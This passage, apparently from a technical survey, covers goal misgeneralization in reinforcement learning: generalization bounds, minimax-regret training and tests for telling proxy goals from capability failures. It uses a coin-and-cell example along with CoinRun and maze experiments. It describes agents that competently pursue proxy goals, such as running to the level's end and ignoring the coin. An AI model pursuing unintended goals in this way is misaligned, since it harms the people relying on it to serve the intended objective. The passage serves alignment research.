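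Return still does not identify a goal. A fourth policy could go to the cell immediately to the right of the coin, or to cell 5 if the coin is there. It would get the full reward in training and an average return of −0.6 in deployment, the same as the policy that goes right. But when the coin is in cell 1, this policy goes to cell 2, while the policy that goes right ends in cell 5. A designer who knew both returns exactly would still have to look at where the agents went to tell the policies apart.

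### Concept shift when the supports differ

Zhao and colleagues replace λ with an explicit measure of concept shift. They average the difference between the training rule and the deployment rule separately over training inputs and deployment inputs, and use the smaller average in their bound.

Chen and Xia object that these averages can be undefined when the training and deployment distributions have different supports. If the label records whether cell 5 is the correct destination, the average over deployment levels can be anything from 0 to 0.8, depending on how one defines the training rule on levels outside the training support.

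The average over training levels is still well defined, because every training level can also occur in deployment. It is 0, because both rules give cell 5 when the coin is there. Zhao and colleagues' measure of concept shift is the smaller of the two averages, so it is 0 however one fills the gap. But this measure is also 0 for Clara, who really does change the goal. Zhao and colleagues' bound is again 0.8 for all three policies. In other cases, the smaller average can depend on how one fills the gap.

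Chen and Xia avoid comparing two rules on the same input. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between points. This pairs training inputs with deployment inputs, preferably nearby ones. The amount of covariate shift, S_cov, is the average distance within the pairs. The amount of concept shift, S_con, is the average distance between the labels of the paired inputs. Each label comes from the setting in which its input actually occurs, so neither rule has to cover unfamiliar inputs. Chen and Xia also add a small penalty that makes the pairing unique and slightly changes S_cov. Their bound is

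ε_deployment(h) ≤ ε_training(h) + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_con

L_h limits how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes. L and L′ limit how quickly the loss can change with the correct label and with the model's output, respectively. The bound covers regression, classification with more than two labels, and partly random labels, as long as these limits exist.

The five-position example is simple enough to calculate without the extra penalty. Each layout can be paired with itself, so only the coin has to move. It moves 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cells with equal probability, so S_cov is 2. If the distance between two labels is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, L and L′ both equal 1. S_con is then 0.8 for Ana, because the paired labels differ in 80% of cases, and 0 for Ben, because the label is always cell 5.

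| Policy | L_h | Ana's bound | Ana's actual error | Ben's bound | Ben's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 2.8 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Go right or freeze | 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 |

Unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this one differs between policies that behave identically in training. But it depends on how strongly a policy reacts to the coin, not on whether the policy pursues the intended goal. If Ana chose the policy with the lowest bound, she would choose the proxy, going right, because it ignores the coin.

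Chen and Xia's measure also gives Ana a concept shift of 0.8, even though her rule never changes. The paired levels have the coin in different places, so their correct destinations differ. Clara's concept shift is also 0.8, because she has the same labels as Ana in both training and deployment. The measure matches the usual definition when the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, there is no extra penalty, and each input determines its label. Otherwise, a positive value does not show that P(Y|X) has changed for any input.

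The bound can still be informative about real data. Chen and Xia tested it on enzyme stability, training a model on 60 enzyme families and applying it to 120 others. The estimated bounds were generally slightly above the actual errors, and a large concept shift between families accounted for much of the model's failure. On PACS, a set of images in different styles, the bounds were much looser but rose and fell with the error.

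Chen and Xia needed labels from the deployment data to calculate S_con. In the five-position example, one such label is enough to distinguish Ana's goal from Ben's if the coin is outside cell 5.

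## Stating the guarantee as regret over levels

The bounds on prediction error don't distinguish an agent that goes to the coin from one that always goes to cell 5, because neither goal appears in them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, includes both goals in its description of the shift. It proves that the usual training objective can leave an agent with the proxy goal, but that training with the minimax regret objective cannot if it comes close enough to achieving that objective.

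### Levels that separate the two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat an environment as a set of possible levels, and a goal as a reward function on those levels. They classify each level by what pursuing the proxy goal costs there:

- Non-distinguishing: every policy that is optimal under the proxy goal is also optimal under the intended goal.
- C-distinguishing: at least one policy that is optimal under the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best achievable return under the intended goal.

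We can score the five-position example as 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. A level with the coin in cell 5 is non-distinguishing. A level with the coin in cell 3 is C-distinguishing for every C below 1, because going to cell 5 scores 0 and going to the coin scores 1.

These definitions treat the two goals differently because training on a level discourages the proxy goal only if pursuing it reduces the reward there. If an obstacle makes the coin unreachable, every policy gets 0, so the level is non-distinguishing even though the coin and the end are in different places. If the obstacle blocks cell 5 instead, all policies are equally good under the proxy goal, but only some go to the coin. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although an agent with the proxy goal might happen to get the coin.

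In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The five-position example has α = 0 and β = 0.8. If the designer randomizes the coin in 2% of the training levels, α is 0.016, because the coin still lands in cell 5 in a fifth of those randomized levels.

Only the distribution of levels changes, not the reward function. If the level is the input, this is covariate shift plus information about which levels separate the two goals. We can't infer that information from the size of the shift, as the earlier example with new layouts and an unmoved coin showed. Clara's case falls outside the definition because she changes the reward function.

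### Two objectives and two theorems

Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds one within a threshold ε of the best. Their two theorems measure "best" differently.

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the expected return over the training levels. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

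- is within ε of the best expected return in training,
- pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and
- falls more than βC short of the best expected return there.

The proof constructs such a policy, which pursues the proxy goal on every level and loses more than C on each distinguishing level. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within ε. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

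The second objective is minimax expected regret. For each policy, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels on which that policy has the highest expected regret. Training then looks for the policy whose worst case is lowest:

minimize over policies π: (maximum over level distributions Λ of the expected regret of π on Λ)

The second theorem states that any policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best expected return in deployment. The proof is short:

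1. The agent observes the level, so some policy is optimal on every level. Its worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most ε.
3. The adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution, so the policy's expected regret there is also at most ε.

This proof uses neither α nor the proxy goal, so the result covers every proxy goal, including those nobody has thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that a policy whose return is within ε of the best under every distribution of levels must have worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible.

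Here are three policies for the five-position example with 2% randomized levels:

| Policy | Average loss in training | Worst-case regret | Average loss in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the coin in cells 3–5, otherwise to cell 5 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Go right | 0.016 | 1 | 0.8 |

At ε = 0.02, maximizing expected return permits all three policies, including the one that loses 0.8 in deployment. At ε = 0.01, maximizing expected return rules out going right but still permits the policy in the middle row. Minimizing worst-case regret rules out both of these policies at either threshold, because the adversary can put the coin in cell 1 every time.

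Part of this contrast comes from applying the same ε to two different quantities. Losing at most 0.02 on every level is a much harder target than losing 0.02 on average. With 2% randomized levels, a strict enough limit on the average loss would also give a guarantee. No level is then more than 50 times as common in deployment as in training, so the deployment loss is at most 50 times the training loss, and an average training loss of 0.0004 would limit the deployment loss to 0.02. Without randomized levels there is no such factor, so no limit on the average training loss would be strict enough.

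### Rare distinguishing levels in ordinary training

The first theorem is consistent with the CoinRun experiments, in which randomizing 2% of the levels helped a great deal. Under the theorem, training might return a policy with the proxy goal, but it might also return one that goes to the coin, and the theorem does not model which one a network tends to learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* takes up that question, asking how to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar environments from its training history.

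Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how rare distinguishing levels can be before training fails. They built three environments in which a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze. In one of them, Keys and Chests, the mouse gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Collecting every key is close to the right behaviour when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when they are plentiful.

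| Environment | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

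"Ordinary training" here is domain randomization, which draws levels from a fixed distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. When α was too low, the agents did badly on those levels but still reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. They still did well on non-distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills.

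A share of 2% was enough for Cheese on a Dish but not for the other two environments, so it is not a general threshold. Two further experiments with Cheese on a Dish help explain the variation. The agent observes the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of object. The researchers had marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they marked the dish in only one grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even at low values of α, and adding grids made it much more likely to fail. The goals and the shares of distinguishing levels were the same in every version, so the difference came from how easy the dish was for the network to learn about.

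The other experiment extended training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With α at 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing, as one would expect if longer training reduces ε. The extra training helped less as α decreased below 0.1%.

### Choosing levels by regret

Training can also search for the rare levels. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework in which the designer specifies what can vary between levels and an algorithm chooses the levels. The paper's method, PAIRED, applies Leonard Savage's minimax regret criterion. It trains three networks together. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train, the antagonist is a second agent playing the same levels, and the adversary builds the levels. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's.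 The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

Suppose the protagonist always goes to cell 5. If the adversary moves the coin to cell 3 and the antagonist goes there, the estimated regret is 1. The adversary therefore learns to produce such levels, and keeps producing them until the protagonist goes to the coin. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimizes worst-case regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist are jointly doing as well as they can, but training may not reach that equilibrium. In their experiments, which tested skill rather than goals, agents trained with PAIRED solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomization never did.

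Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that each keep a buffer of 4,096 high-regret levels for training. Prioritized level replay draws new levels from the training distribution and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL also makes random edits to the levels, such as adding a wall. In the main experiments, these edits could create more distinguishing levels from existing ones but could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

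In most settings, both methods trained on distinguishing levels far more often than α alone would have produced, and the agents pursued the intended goal at values of α where domain randomization failed. In Cheese in the Corner, every version succeeded at an α of 1%. The most successful combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best achievable return, was robust in all three environments at every positive α, down to 0.001%.

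That calculation was possible only because a graph algorithm can solve such small mazes. As *TRACED* (2025) notes, nobody knows the optimal policy in a complex environment, so regret-based methods rely on approximations. The practical estimate in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments was

estimated regret = highest return ever achieved on the level − current average return

This estimate can miss the failure it is supposed to find. If an agent has only gone to cell 5, its highest return on a level with the coin in cell 3 is 0. The true regret is 1, but the estimate is then 0, so the adversary has no incentive to keep the level. Random exploration early in training will often find a single piece of cheese, but it is much less likely to find and open three scarce chests. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

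The second theorem allows for an imperfect adversary but gives a weaker guarantee. If the adversary always comes within η of the highest regret, the loss in deployment can be as large as ε + η. When returns lie between 0 and 1, an adversary that misses a regret of 1 therefore leaves no guarantee. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and propose a new one that did better in their tests.

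Regret-based training also failed when α was 0, since neither method could then obtain a distinguishing level. But ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0 when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let its edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. Some agents that did well on average still failed when the cheese was in particular positions. The researchers found these failures by testing agents on 122 copies of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place. The policy in the middle row of the earlier table has the same kind of defect.

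### Worst-case return

An adversary could simply look for levels on which the agent's return is lowest. In the five-position example this would make no difference, because the best return is 1 on every level and regret is 1 minus the return. The two criteria can disagree when some levels offer less than others. Dennis and colleagues give this example:

| | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Worst return | Worst regret |
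|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Policy A has the better worst-case return, but it gives up 100 on one level to avoid losing 1 on the other, so policy B has the lower worst-case regret.

If the five-position example also includes a level with an unreachable coin, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, so worst-case return can no longer distinguish going to the coin from going right. The worst-case regrets of these two policies are still 0 and 1, respectively, because every policy has zero regret on an impossible level.

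Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that maximizing worst-case return permits goal misgeneralization in environments like this. In practice, agents trained this way in Cheese in the Corner failed to learn even the non-distinguishing levels. Unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the adversary's buffer for most values of α, compared with about 18% of the non-distinguishing levels that the generator normally produces. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for predictors: minimizing the worst-case error over a set of possible test distributions doesn't guarantee small regret on all of them, but minimizing the worst-case regret does, under suitable conditions.

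### Conditions for the guarantee

The designer has to be able to generate distinguishing levels before deployment. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal, but the generator has to be able to vary the feature that separates it from the intended goal. In CoinRun, for example, the generator has to be able to move the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect simulators and learned models of the world to make a wide range of levels available. Where such a range isn't available, they suggest other approaches, such as having the agent ask an expert for help.

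The second theorem also requires deployment levels to come from the set available to the adversary, although training need not have sampled them. It does not cover a level with two coins if the designer's set contains only levels with one. Partial coverage may still help. In one experiment, the distinguishing training levels had the cheese only in a limited region around the corner. Regret-based training sometimes produced agents that could find the cheese anywhere in the maze, but domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region.

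The reward function has to be right on the distinguishing levels because regret depends on it. Going right has a worst-case regret of 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. The search for high regret could also magnify mistakes in the reward function. Suppose a bug in Ana's program rewards the agent for going to cell 1, instead of the coin, whenever the coin is in cell 2. If 2% of levels are randomized, the bug affects only 0.4% of training. But an adversary would measure a regret of 1 for an agent that correctly went to the coin, and would keep choosing those levels until the agent learned to go to cell 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases and leave the problem to future work.

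The proof of the second theorem also relies on the agent observing the whole level. Suppose that the screen hides the coin on some levels. Against an adversary, the agent's best policy on those levels is to guess uniformly, which gives a regret of 0.8. Since no policy can have a lower worst-case regret, the objective does not reward the agent for reducing its regret below 0.8 on levels where the coin is visible. When the agent sees the coin in one of cells 1 to 4, it could go there only 20% of the time and otherwise go to cell 5. In the original deployment distribution, where the coin is always visible, this policy would have an average regret of 0.64.

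Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that training does stagnate in this way, with the adversary choosing only levels where the agent cannot improve. They refined the objective so that the agent keeps learning on the remaining levels.

Hidden information causes another problem when levels are chosen adaptively, because this changes how often each level occurs. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) calls this "curriculum-induced covariate shift". If the coin is always hidden but is in cell 5 in 60% of deployment levels, the agent should go to cell 5. An agent trained against an adversary that spreads the coin evenly would guess uniformly and succeed only 20% of the time.

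Even an exact value for regret does not show whether deploying the agent does harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that comparisons with the best achievable return can't distinguish a beneficial outcome from a detrimental one, and propose comparing the agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. In the five-position example, going right has an average return of 0.2 in deployment, which is better than the 0 without an agent. If running the agent reduced the return by 0.5 on every level, the average would be −0.3, which is worse than having no agent. The regret is 0.8 in both cases, because the reduction also lowers the best achievable return from 1 to 0.5. A guarantee of low regret is more informative here, because even with the reduction, a policy within 0.02 of the best would have an average return of at least 0.48, which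 is better than having no agent.

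## Testing for competence and identifying the goal pursued

The category and size of a shift describe the levels, not the agent's behaviour in them, so they can't distinguish goal misgeneralization from a capability failure. Before calling a failure goal misgeneralization, researchers have to test whether the agent is still competent and identify which goal its behaviour serves.

### Agents and devices

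Langosco and colleagues give a formal test of competence, which they base on Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and devices* (2018). The test compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One explanation is that an agent chose its actions to achieve a goal. The other is that a device followed a fixed rule for turning observations into actions. Since the observer doesn't know which goal or which rule, each explanation averages over many possibilities:

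p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here R is a reward function and d is a device. The priors η(R) and η(d) are the probabilities the observer assigns to them before seeing any behaviour. The other factor is the probability that an agent with that goal, or that device, would produce the trajectory.

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average over its trajectories there. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal R given a trajectory τ is then proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R), where η(R) is the prior probability of R.

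In the five-position example, suppose the agent can go to any of the five cells or stay put. The observer considers six goals equally likely: reaching the coin and reaching each of the five cells. Agents make no mistakes. A device takes whichever of the six actions its table lists for the coin's cell, and all 6⁵ = 7,776 tables are equally likely. The observer watches five deployment episodes, one with the coin in each cell, and treats them as a single trajectory.

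| Policy | p_agent | p_device | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1/6 | 1/7,776 | High | Success |
| Go right | 1/6 | 1/7,776 | Low | Goal misgeneralization |
| Go right or freeze | 0 | 1/7,776 | Low | Capability failure |

The test separates the two failures that had the same error rate and the same error bound. The observer needs deployment levels because reaching the coin and reaching cell 5 explain "go right" equally well in training, so each has a probability of ½. After the five deployment episodes, reaching cell 5 is the only goal left.

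These results depend on which goals and devices the observer considers. A policy of going to the cell just to the right of the coin fits none of the six goals, so it counts as a device. If the observer adds that goal, p_agent becomes 1/7 and the policy counts as an agent. Similarly, if the observer considers only devices that can't see the coin, there are six, one for each action. "Go right" then has a probability of 1/6 under both explanations, so the test no longer classifies it as goal misgeneralization.

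### The gridworld check

Langosco and colleagues checked their definition on a grid of 20 × 20 squares. They did not train a network for this. Instead, they scripted four kinds of trajectory, all from random starting points:

- Normal: take the shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place.
- Goal misgeneralization: take the shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved.
- Capability failure: move at random for 50 steps, but on meeting the path from the original start to the goal, follow it. This imitates a policy that has memorized a single route.
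- Robust: take the shortest path to the goal wherever it is.

Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal prior probability. To allow for mistakes, agents moved at random instead of towards the goal with probability ε, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1. A device's only input was the type of square in front of it.

| Trajectory | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
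|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A lower number in the middle columns means a more probable trajectory. If the logarithms are natural, the misgeneralizing trajectory is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture. The odds for the capability failure favour a device by only about 14 to 1. Neither explanation fits the capability failure well, because random movement serves no goal and follows no simple rule.

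The definition therefore classifies clear-cut behaviour correctly, but trained networks may behave less clearly than these scripts. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and the calculation soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments. Training a new network on every possible reward function and recording what it does would avoid simple assumptions about how agents act, but this is also intractable. Systems of several agents also don't fit naturally into the division between agents and devices. For CoinRun, the researchers measured competence more simply, by whether the agent reached the end of the level.

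### Capability after light tuning

Shah and colleagues define competence in terms of further training. A model is capable of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning could mean changing a language model's prompt or training on a small amount of extra data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already performs the corresponding task well, without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then has three conditions in the test setting:

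- The model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

This definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, and it applies to systems trained without rewards. It must restrict what counts as a goal, because any behaviour is consistent with the goal of behaving in exactly that way. For their examples, Shah and colleagues required a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the maximum.

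The two definitions can conflict. Suppose that in deployment the coin is on a high ledge, and reaching it takes a kind of jump that no training level required. The agent runs under the ledge to the end of the level. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low and the goal of reaching the end explains the trajectory well. Suppose also that the agent would need nearly as much training to learn the jump as an untrained network would. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a capability failure, because the agent was never capable of achieving the intended goal.

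An example can also fail Langosco and colleagues' test but meet all three of Shah and colleagues' conditions. If devices can't see the coin, "go right" in the five-position example is no more probable for an agent than for a device, so the example fails the test. But it still meets the three conditions if a few levels with moved coins are enough to teach the agent to go to the coin.

Shah and colleagues' definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because an agent that lacks a skill needs to learn that skill as well as a new goal. Langosco and colleagues' definition is more useful for judging the danger, because an agent that competently runs to the wrong place can do harm there whether or not it could have reached the right one.

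To apply the tuning test, someone must also decide what "quickly" means. The CoinRun agent trained for 200 million steps. If it learned to go to moved coins after another 2 million, it would clearly pass, but 100 million would be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional. Langosco and colleagues' experiment with randomized levels doesn't show how much tuning the agent would need, because they trained new agents instead of tuning the old one. The result may also depend on how much of the network is tuned, because its internal features seem to contain little usable information about the coin.

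### Two proxies in one network

Once researchers have established that an agent is competent, they can test a hypothesis about its goal on levels where rival goals lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped or turned back, but this one kept moving right in all 114 trials. If the trials were independent, an agent that stopped or turned back more than 2.6% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this result.

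The critic's estimates, by contrast, were highest just before the wall. The researchers also calculated how strongly each pixel affected these estimates. The end wall affected them at least as much as the coin did, although this method couldn't rule out some influence from the coin.

The actor and critic share the layers that process the screen, and the actor is trained to increase the critic's estimates. Even so, they learned different proxies from the same training, and both went through the same shift. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, which it never did.

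Langosco and colleagues attribute the difference to inductive bias. Another likely factor is that training never required the actor's behaviour past the wall to match the critic's estimates. The episode ended at the coin, so until then an actor that always moved right took the actions those estimates favoured. Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could diverge in the same way from a critic that had learned the correct values.

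The permeable wall doesn't fully identify the actor's goal. The agent always starts on the left, so "move right" and "move away from the start" still predict the same behaviour. A mirrored level, with the start on the right, would distinguish them.

An agent may also have learned a mixture of goals. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner. Agents trained with larger regions found cheese elsewhere more often, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, so there is no simple answer to whether their goal was the cheese or the corner.

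### Measuring preferences

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young measure how strongly agents prefer one object to another. They trained agents to find objects in small mazes. The goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Twelve agents trained on one goal object each. Another 96 had a second training stage, with one of eight goal objects. The training of another 190 agents also included a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

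Each of the 298 agents then played 100 episodes in each of 276 evaluation environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal. Brown and Young recorded which object the agent reached first, and tested whether a single score s for each object could summarize an agent's choices:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

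For example, if an agent chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, it should choose A over C 90% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Their predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

Training had not rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects, so their consistency is good evidence that their behaviour remained coherent. It doesn't show that the networks represent goals, because a network that simply moved towards whatever stood out most could also have a consistent set of scores.

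On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but the balance depended on the training object. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. In Langosco and colleagues' maze with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent also favoured colour over shape. A designer therefore can't safely infer an agent's goal from a general rule that networks favour shape.

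### The effect of earlier training

Brown and Young developed a model, "latent policy gradients", that predicts an agent's preferences from the goals it trained on. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn. Every colour and shape starts with a value of 0, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's and shape's values. Training on an object raises its colour's and shape's values by the same amount until the object's value reaches 1.

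| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, because the agent has learned to value red. Training only has to add another 0.5, which it divides between red and the cross shape.

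The real agents showed the same effects:

- Early preferences persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still had strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds.
- Shared features became stronger and inhibited new ones. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.
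- Order mattered when the two goals shared a feature. In these cases, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it belonged to the second goal instead of the first. Without a shared feature, Brown and Young found no strong order effects.

The full model lets features differ in how quickly agents learn to value them. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. These strengths fit the behavior of the two agents that trained on a single red object, since red is weaker than the cross but stronger than the diamond.

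These experiments show that the shift doesn't determine which goal an agent pursues. One agent can train on red diamonds and then red crosses, while another trains on the same objects in the opposite order. In each level, the agent is rewarded for reaching the only object there. The two agents' pooled training levels have the same distribution, so if both agents are evaluated in the same environment, the shift from the pooled levels has the same category and size. But their preferences can differ because they trained in a different order.

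If only the last stage counted as training, the shifts for these two agents would be different. But two agents with the same last stage and different first stages would then face the same shift, and they can still have different preferences because early preferences persist. In the five-position example, one agent might train first with the coin anywhere and then with the coin always in cell 5, while another trains only with the coin in cell 5. If early preferences persist there too, then when the coin is moved again, the first agent may keep going to it and the second may go right.

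The order of training stages usually has a smaller effect than the overall training history. Brown and Young measured their model's prediction error by KL divergence. The full model had an error of 0.151. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, at 0.153, but one that ignored everything before the last stage had an error of 0.204. Treating every outcome as equally likely gave an error of 0.368.

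Each agent trained from only one random starting point, so a difference between two individual agents could be due to chance. The averages over many agents are more reliable. All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm in simple mazes, so these effects may be stronger or weaker in other settings.

### Predicting choices from past behaviour

Testing an agent in a new environment isn't always safe, so an observer may have to rely on its behaviour in familiar ones. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if the observer can rule out at least one action after a shift, and "strongly predictable" if only one action remains possible. The five-position example showed earlier how strict their condition for ruling out an action can be.

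Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It has learned exactly how each treatment affects its patients, and the observer has the same data. The AI then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Two causal models fit all the data:

| | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 80% |
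| Model B | 80% | 40% |

The AI would choose treatment 1 if it had learned model A and treatment 0 if it had learned model B. The observer can't tell which model it has learned.

Bellot and colleagues measure how much the observer knows by calculating the smallest advantage the AI could expect from one treatment over the other. If this is above 0, the observer can rule out the other treatment. If it is −1, the lowest possible value, the data are no help. Here it is −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −0.8 for the reverse, so the data narrow the possibilities without ruling out either choice.

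Knowing how the inputs have changed may not be enough either. Suppose the AI moves to an older population, in which 90% of patients have high blood pressure instead of 40%. Even if both the AI and the observer know this, the bounds are −0.55 and −1. If they know only that the way blood pressure arises has changed, but not how, both bounds are −1 whatever the AI did before.

All these figures assume that the observer knows the AI's goal, but in goal misgeneralization the AI may be pursuing a proxy. Suppose the proxy counts as successes at least 90% of the patients who do well by the intended measure. The bounds for patients with fixed blood pressure then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer can't assume any connection between the two measures, both bounds are −1 and the AI could choose either treatment.

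Agreement in training doesn't solve this problem. With a proxy, the bound for an action is

(rate of agreement) × (probability in training of the new condition and success together) − 1

In the five-position example, the proxy and the intended goal agree in every training episode, so the rate of agreement is 1. But if someone moves the coin to cell 3, the new condition never occurred in training. Its probability is 0 and the bound is −1.

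In slides about this work, Bellot and colleagues describe their results as the limits of a purely data-driven approach that assumes nothing beyond the agent's competence. They suggest that prior knowledge about how the agent makes decisions could improve the bounds. Data from more environments can also help. *General agents contain world models* notes that in inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows how the environment works can fully determine an agent's reward function only by knowing its optimal policy in several environments. Some ambiguity about the reward function is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. It does matter whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level, and observing it in a level with the coin in another cell can show which.

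Brown and Young predicted their agents' choices much more successfully than these limits might suggest. The two results are compatible because Bellot and colleagues allow for every causal model that fits the data, including models that a real network would be unlikely to learn. Brown and Young had already seen how their agents chose in unfamiliar mazes, or how similar networks turned out after similar training. A designer with neither kind of evidence would have much less basis for predicting an agent's choices, even with a complete description of the shift.

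## Classifying harder cases

In the five-position example, only the coin's cell changes, the designer knows where the agent should go, and the screen shows the change before the agent acts. Few published experiments meet all three conditions. The designer may not have decided what the agent should do in the new setting, the agent may cause the shift itself, or its observations may reveal the shift only after it makes a mistake.

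### A choice that training never settled

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The line's position was random in training, so no location could serve as a proxy, and the ambiguity was between colour and shape.

Let X be the screen and Y the location of the object that the agent should reach. The change from training to test mazes is covariate shift whether the designer wants the agent to reach lines or yellow objects, but no category applies if the designer has not decided which. No training maze contained a gem or a red line, so the test mazes lie outside the training support.

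A narrower X gives a different result. If X is an object's colour, Y is whether the object is a goal, and the designer wants lines, then P(goal | yellow) falls from 1 to 0, which is concept shift. If X is the object's shape, P(goal | line) stays at 1.

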